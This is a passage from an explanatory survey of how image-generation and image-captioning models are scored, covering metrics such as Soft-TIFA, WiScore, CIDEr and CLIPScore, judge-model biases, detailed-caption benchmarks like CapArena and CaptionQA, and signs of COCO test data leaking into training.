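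If an image shows three brown pigs instead of three pink ones, Soft-TIFA's probabilities might be 0.95 for the pigs, 0.90 for the number and 0.20 for the colour. The ordinary average is 0.68, which gives partial credit for the correct elements. The geometric mean, (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20)^(1/3), is only 0.56 because a low value has more effect when the probabilities are multiplied. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to estimate how many prompts a model gets entirely right.

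They tested how often each score was higher for a correct image than for an incorrect one. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was higher for the correct image 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, all with the same VQA model. The geometric mean is less accurate as an estimate of the success rate. People passed 31.0% of Gemini's images, but Gemini's Soft-TIFA score was 44.6. This can happen because an image with one clear mistake still adds to the total (0.56 in the brown pigs example).

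Question-based scores can also drift away from human judgment. Kamath and colleagues compared three generations of the VQA model Qwen-VL. With VQAScore, each generation agreed well with people on images from generators older than itself, and less and less well on images from newer ones. Agreement declined less with Soft-TIFA, perhaps because a question about one pig's colour is easier than one about the whole scene. The researchers don't rule out a larger decline later and recommend regular checks against human judgment.

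How well a score works also depends on what it is used to check. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of 2,400 generated images in eight categories. The table gives correlations with those ratings.

| What the prompt tests | Best score | Its correlation | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
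| Shape | ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Left, right, above, below | VQAScore | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| In front of, behind | DSG | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Actions and other relations | HPS | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Counting | TIFA | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

DA Score and DSG also use questions. DA Score's questions check whether each object has the right attributes, while DSG first turns the prompt into a network of objects and relations. ImageReward and HPS were instead trained on people's preferences between images. No score was best in more than two categories, and CLIPScore was never among the top two.

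Even the best correlations for shape, position and counting are only around 0.4 to 0.5, so clear prompts about visible facts evidently don't guarantee accurate marking. The question-based scores also tended to cluster near the maximum, making it hard to tell a good image from a slightly better one. All the images came from old systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, so the score that works best for each category could well differ for current models.

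### Common sense with a recorded answer

CdSprites+ and GenEval avoid prompts that need outside knowledge. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test that knowledge. Most of its 1,000 prompts don't name the thing to draw. A model has to infer that "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" means a violin, or that a maple leaf in summer should be green. The prompts cover culture (400), time and place (300), and natural science (300).

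Niu and colleagues recorded an explanation of the expected content for every prompt. They also removed candidate prompts with several equally plausible answers, which would exclude one about a white dusting that could be sugar or flour. A judge model receives the prompt, the explanation and the image, so it doesn't have to infer the expected content. A program can therefore mark images that require common sense as long as somebody writes down the answer beforehand, but COCO's captions have no such record.

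Some of the expected answers in WISE remain debatable. For a plant often given on Mother's Day, the expected answer is a carnation, but plenty of people give roses. Niu and colleagues tried to limit cultural bias by including nearly equal numbers of Western and non-Western prompts in the culture section.

In the original version of WISE, GPT-4o gives each image 0, 1 or 2 points for consistency with the prompt (C), realism (R) and aesthetic quality (A). These are combined into one score from 0 to 1:

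WiScore = (0.7C + 0.2R + 0.1A) / 2

A beautiful, realistic image of a piano for the Einstein prompt would get no points for consistency and full points for the other two criteria, for a score of 0.30. A correct but mediocre image of a violin, with 2, 1 and 1 points, would get 0.85. The correct image still scores much higher, but a model can get up to 0.30 per image even if it gets every answer wrong.

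Bagel with written reasoning scored highest of the 20 models in the study, at 0.70. Changing the judge hardly affected the ranking but did affect the scores. Qwen-Image scored 0.62 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.57 with a Qwen model and 0.50 with a Gemini model.

To separate knowledge from drawing ability, Niu and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the clues with direct requests, such as "Carnation". Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.62 to 0.88, so it could draw many of the things it had failed to identify. In a follow-up with a different judge, however, 60% of the difficult prompts were still difficult after rewriting. In physics, the figure was 85%. Supplying the knowledge that a pond freezes at minus ten degrees apparently doesn't ensure that a model can draw the ice properly.

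An updated version, WISE Verified, revises the prompts and uses an openly available Qwen model as the judge. According to *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), the judge now checks only whether the knowledge in the image is correct. The table compares scores under the two versions.

| Model | Original WISE | WISE Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
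| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.51 |

*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) reports the original scores for the first two models, and *RS-Gen* (2026) reports their newer ones. Qwen-Image's drop is consistent with it having earned marks for attractive but wrong images, though the new prompts and judge may also have contributed. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports 0.89 for Nano Banana on the original version, so the best models have improved greatly since Bagel's 0.70.

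The highest WISE score in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, from November 2026, came from several models working together. The image generator scored only 46.3 out of 100 on its own. When other models first planned the image and drew on outside information, the same generator scored 88.6, or 91.5 with GPT-6 as the planner. The paper doesn't establish which step raised the score. But a high WISE score no longer means that the image generator itself has the knowledge, since another model can work out the answer and specify what to draw.

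## Long captions from multimodal language models

COCO's reference captions average about ten words, since its instructions told workers to leave out unimportant details. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, write far more unless a user asks them to be brief. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) told a range of models to "Describe this image in detail", and their captions averaged 317 words. This difference in length becomes a problem when a program compares a model's caption with COCO's references.

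### A true detail that costs marks

Suppose the only reference caption for a photograph is "a dog sleeps on a red couch". One model writes exactly that. Another writes "a dog sleeps on a red couch under a round window while snow falls outside", which is also true.

This simplified calculation uses only the single-word part of CIDEr-D, gives no weight to "a", "on", "under" and "while", and weights all other words equally. The reference has four words that count. The longer caption has nine, including those four, so its similarity to the reference is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. Because it is also eight words longer than the reference, the length penalty multiplies that by e^(−8²/72), or 0.41. The longer caption therefore scores 2.7 out of 10, while the shorter one scores 10.

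The score would be the same if the window were square and the sun were shining. The penalty for forty extra words reduces the score to less than a billionth of its original value, however accurate the caption is.

*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) measured this effect on COCO's test images. It asked models either to describe each image briefly or to answer a default prompt such as "What is the content of the image?"

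| Captions | Average words | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.786 |
| InstructBLIP, default | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.828 |
| LLaVA-1.5, brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA-1.5, default | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 |
| IDEFICS-3, brief | 14.2 | 62.2 | 0.801 |
| IDEFICS-3, default | 123.6 | 8.3 | 0.777 |
| Human | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 |

InstructBLIP lost nearly all of its CIDEr score because the prompt changed. IDEFICS-3 wrote the longest captions but scored higher than LLaVA-1.5, presumably because a few of its captions were short.

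CLIPScore changed much less. Sarto and colleagues conclude that recent scores that use the image remain reliable for long captions, and prefer those that don't need reference captions. But nobody rated the captions in this test, so a steady CLIPScore could also mean that the score is insensitive to the content of the extra words.

### Short captions with human ratings

The same survey has better evidence on short captions. It compares scores with human ratings on several datasets, including Polaris and Flickr8k-Expert, where people graded captions from 1 to 4. It also uses FOIL, the altered COCO captions on which Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore. The first two columns below are correlations, with 100 as perfect agreement. The last column shows how often the true caption scored higher than the altered one.

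| Score | Flickr8k-Expert | Polaris | FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 46.3 | 66.2% |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 52.1 | 85.7% |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 52.3 | 87.2% |
| CLIPScore with references | 53.0 | 52.3 | 91.0% |
| HiFi-S | 58.4 | not reported | not reported |

HiFi-S, which needs no reference captions, breaks both the image and the caption into a hierarchy of parts, compares them, and uses a language model to assess fluency. It outperforms BLEU-4 by a wide margin on Flickr8k-Expert, but CLIPScore's lead over CIDEr nearly disappears on Polaris, where captioning models wrote many of the captions. Adding references to CLIPScore improved its results on two of these three tests and did not worsen them on the third.

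### CapArena: people compare detailed captions

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected the human judgments that the long-caption test lacked. They had 14 models write detailed captions for photographs from DOCCI, the set with long human descriptions. They first asked people to grade each caption from 1 to 5, but the graders agreed too little, so they instead showed people two captions of the same photograph and asked which was better.

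More than ten graduate students made 6,522 of these comparisons, spending an average of 142 seconds on each. Their guidelines were to judge captions on accuracy and coverage of the important content, and to penalize invented objects heavily. If two captions were about equally good, they were supposed to reject one that was noticeably too long.

A statistical model then turned the choices into a ranking. GPT-4o came first with 1,171 points, ahead of the human descriptions with 1,142. But in direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-4o's caption to the human one 49% of the time, so the two were about level. All the models tested are now old.

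Automatic scores were then used to make the same choices. The last column of the table is derived from the published rank correlations. With 14 models there are 91 pairs, and a random ranking would get about 45 of them wrong.

| Score | Uses references | Same choice as people | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | yes | 62.7% | 7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | no | 62.8% | 9 |
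| VDC-Score | yes | 55.7% | 12 |
| METEOR | yes | 57.6% | 19 |
| Longer caption wins | no | 58.5% | 19 |
| BLEU-4 | yes | 47.4% | 31 |
| SPICE | yes | 41.7% | 35 |
| CIDEr | yes | 38.4% | 55 |
| CLIPScore | no | 32.5% | 66 |

Two people judging the same captions agreed 68.3% of the time. CIDEr and CLIPScore ranked the models worse than a random ordering did. This contradicts the favourable interpretation of CLIPScore's stability on COCO. METEOR ranked the models no better than a rule that always picks the longer caption.

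CIDEr failed even though the references were long. Detailed captions of the same photograph can differ in length by dozens of words, and its length penalty then reduces the score to almost zero. METEOR has no such penalty and gives more credit for covering the words in the reference, which probably explains why it did better.

The judge model with references gave the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.943. The references corrected the order of two pairs of models but made no difference to individual choices, so GPT-4o gained little from them. References matter more for weaker scoring methods. VDC-Score, which turns the reference into questions and has a language model check the caption's answers, ranked the models far better than CLIPScore, which only has the image. References still help if they contain the details a long caption might mention.

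Cheng and colleagues also released an automated version, CapArena-Auto, which uses 600 DOCCI photographs and costs about $4 per test. GPT-4o, given the human description, compares a new model's captions with those of three baseline models. A win adds a point and a loss subtracts one. The advertised "94.3% correlation with human rankings" is a rank correlation of 0.943, not the share of decisions that are right. It corresponds to eight wrongly ordered pairs out of 91. METEOR, a word-matching method from 2005, reached a respectable correlation of 0.859 when run against DOCCI's descriptions.

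CapArena has few images of art and no medical images. GPT-4o came first in the human ranking and is also one of the baselines and the judge.

### What reference-free scores miss

A score can correlate with human ratings and still reward obvious mistakes. *ContextRef*, by Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, took 204 image descriptions from Wikipedia, along with the articles around them, and damaged this data in ten ways, each of which should lower a sound score. None of the scores it tested passed all ten checks.

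The table shows how often two of the metrics fell on the test set. The first is a version of CLIPScore that also considers the article. The second, Frozen, uses the probability that a language model assigns to the description.

| Damage | CLIP-based score | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a different image | 100% | 66.7% |
| Words in random order | 67.6% | 100% |
| Names and dates replaced | 76.2% | 85.7% |
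| Irrelevant sentence at the end | 80.5% | 2.4% |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9% | 0% |
| Article from a different image | 43.9% | 58.5% |

Frozen always scored a description higher when it appeared twice, since repeated text is easy to predict. This is alarming in a score for long captions. Further training on the damaged examples fixed the CLIP-based score's problem with repetition, but lowered its correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.30.

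It barely helped with the last row. A picture of a sculpture in a park needs a different description in an article about sculpture than in one about photographic composition, but these scores hardly reflected the difference. The study's models date from 2023 or earlier, and its test set has only about forty descriptions.

*A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics* (Charles, Panda and colleagues, 2025) later found similar gaps in CLIPScore using 5,000 COCO images. Shuffling a caption's words reduced CLIPScore by only about 10%. Captions that put an object on the wrong side of the image scored 0.2354 on average, compared with 0.2356 for correct ones. These captions came from a fixed template, so natural sentences might give somewhat different results. Longer captions tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.21) and some of them may have been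 better captions.

CLIP's usual text encoder also accepts only 77 tokens, as Kreiss and colleagues note, so it may never process the later parts of a long description. This limit can't fully explain CLIPScore's failure in CapArena, because LongCLIPScore, a variant for longer text, still put 51 of the 91 pairs in the wrong order.

### What judge models prefer

Judge models can process a whole paragraph, but their preferences bias their grades. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images from nocaps and then grade all 54,000 captions, including their own. They adjusted the grades for each judge's general level because some judges grade more generously than others. They also adjusted for how the other judges rated each captioning model, because a model might deserve the high grade it gives itself.

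After these adjustments, all 12 models, including GPT-4o, still favoured their own captions, with or without human references. Some also favoured captions from other models in the same family. Combining several judges reduced the bias. The captions were single sentences, so the size of the bias for paragraphs is unknown.

The judges may also make little use of the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had judge models choose between two answers to a question about an image and compared their choices with people's. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

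The judges mostly picked the more informative answer. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. The judge chose an answer with an invented name over one that correctly said the name wasn't visible, even though the same model had answered correctly when asked the question directly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. The gap was still about 45 points after the researchers equalized the lengths of the answers.

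These were answers to questions rather than captions, but the result is relevant to CapArena because people there often preferred the longer caption. A judge could therefore agree with them fairly often without checking the photograph. Including a judge that worked without the image would have shown how much the other judges checked it, but CapArena's comparison had no such judge.

Zou and colleagues improved the judges by having them first use the image to write a corrected version of the candidate answers, then compare the candidates with this self-written reference. Accuracy rose by up to 9.8%. *PRIMEAPE*, a November 2026 multilingual test of judge models, still finds biases toward longer responses and responses from related models.

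### CaptionQA: can the caption replace the image?

Yang and colleagues test a model's description of an image by having a separate language model, Qwen2.5-72B, answer multiple-choice questions using only that description. This avoids asking a judge which caption is better. The benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about fifty per image. The images cover everyday scenes, documents, shopping pages and robotics.

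A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. Except on yes-or-no questions, the reader can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", which scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the average for guessing. If a caption leads to 30 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 15 "cannot answer" responses on fifty four-option questions, it scores (30 + 15 × 0.30)/50, or 69%. A caption therefore loses fewer points for leaving something out than for getting it wrong. An empty caption would score about 30% on four-option questions, so a score of 50% is less impressive than it sounds.

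GPT-5 scored highest, at 90.3%. It answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when given the images, so its captions left out some useful information. Other models' captions left out far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when answering from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the reader relied on their captions.

Longer captions scored higher, up to a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% with very short captions and 90.1% with very long ones. Across models, increasing the average length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points, but increasing it further to 471 added less than half a point. Giving models a list of topics to cover made the results worse, because they tended to fill it in like a form. A ten-word COCO reference can't show which of two 300-word captions has the useful details.

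The questions may favour the leading models. GPT-5 helped write them, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro screened them. Questions went straight into the benchmark if both models agreed with the proposed answer, and people reviewed the rest. GPT-5's near-perfect score on the images results partly from this selection. A false statement also doesn't lower a caption's score unless a question covers it.

### CAPEval: separate scores for coverage and precision

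Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, went back to human references in August 2026, but much longer ones. People described 300 images in detail (one example has 545 words), and the researchers split each description into a checklist of single facts. A judge model reads a new caption, without the image, and marks each fact as correct, wrong or not mentioned. There are two scores:

Coverage = (correct + wrong) / all facts on the checklist

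Precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

If a caption gets 45 of 100 checklist facts right, gets 15 wrong and omits 40, its Coverage is 60% and its Precision is 75%. Calling a red car blue raises Coverage because the caption mentions the colour. Describing a parrot that isn't in the image affects neither score if the checklist has no fact about a parrot. Precision is therefore narrower than the paper's description of it as the correctness of "all claims expressed in the caption".

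Liu and colleagues then tested how well the scores predict the performance of models trained on the captions. Ten models captioned the same 1.2 million images, and the researchers used each set of captions to train models that answer questions about images and, with smaller samples, models that generate images. Within each task, only the captions differed. Coverage better predicted performance on question answering, while Precision better predicted performance on image generation. Ten extra points of Precision were associated with a gain of roughly two points on the image-generation tests.

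Bigger models didn't always write more useful captions. Captions from the smallest InternVL3.5 model, with one billion parameters, led to slightly better question answering than those from the eight-billion-parameter model (58.5 against 57.3).

Ten captioning models are very few for separating the effects of Coverage and Precision, especially since the two have a correlation of about 0.8 across these models. The link between Precision and image generation looks fairly solid, since it remains when the two weakest captioning models are excluded. The claim that Precision reduces hallucination has much weaker support, with a p-value of 0.124.

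### COCO in the training data

Some of the 1.2 million training images in that experiment came from COCO. This is ordinary practice, and COCO's makers released its training portion for this purpose. But a model trained on COCO's captions has an advantage on COCO over one that wasn't, and a model that has seen the test captions may be repeating them from memory.

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, used a method called MM-Detect to look for signs of memorization. They hid key words in a caption and asked a model to fill them in, given the image. They then repeated the test after translating the caption into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. A model that does much better on the original wording may have been trained on it.

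On 1,000 captions from COCO's validation set, nine of 12 models did better with the original wording than with rewritten captions. GPT-4o had the largest gap, with 58.1% correct on the originals and 54.4% on the rewritten captions. The gap was 2.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This is weak evidence of leakage for any single model. GPT-4o got 231 captions right only in the original and 194 only in the rewritten version. By a standard paired test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Translation can also make a caption clumsier and harder to complete.

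In a controlled experiment, Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with and without COCO's training captions. Training on the captions raised its success rate from 32.5% to 38.1% on the original validation captions, and from 31.9% to 34.9% on the rewritten ones. More than half of the advantage survived the rewriting, so the model had apparently learned general patterns in COCO's captions, beyond their exact wording. However, the LLaVA-1.5 in the main comparison had a gap of only 0.6 points between original and rewritten captions, the same as the version trained without COCO captions, so the method may miss some exposure.

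None of this shows how much leakage adds to a CIDEr score, but it very likely adds something, because CIDEr rewards COCO's typical wording. Even without leaked test captions, Sharma and colleagues' Transformer scored about three times as high on COCO's test when trained on COCO instead of Conceptual Captions. A high COCO score from a model with undisclosed training data could therefore reflect good captioning, familiarity with COCO's style, or memorized test captions.

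Newer studies suggest that leakage is hard to rule out. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) deliberately trained models on test data and found that earlier detection methods either missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and answers that weren't in their input. If a model reproduced a COCO test caption word for word without being shown it, that would be much stronger evidence of leakage than a gap of a few points in guessed words.

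Using new photographs reduces the risk of overlap with training data only temporarily. Cheng and colleagues considered DOCCI safe because its images were newer than most of their models' training data, but models trained since its release may have been trained on those images.
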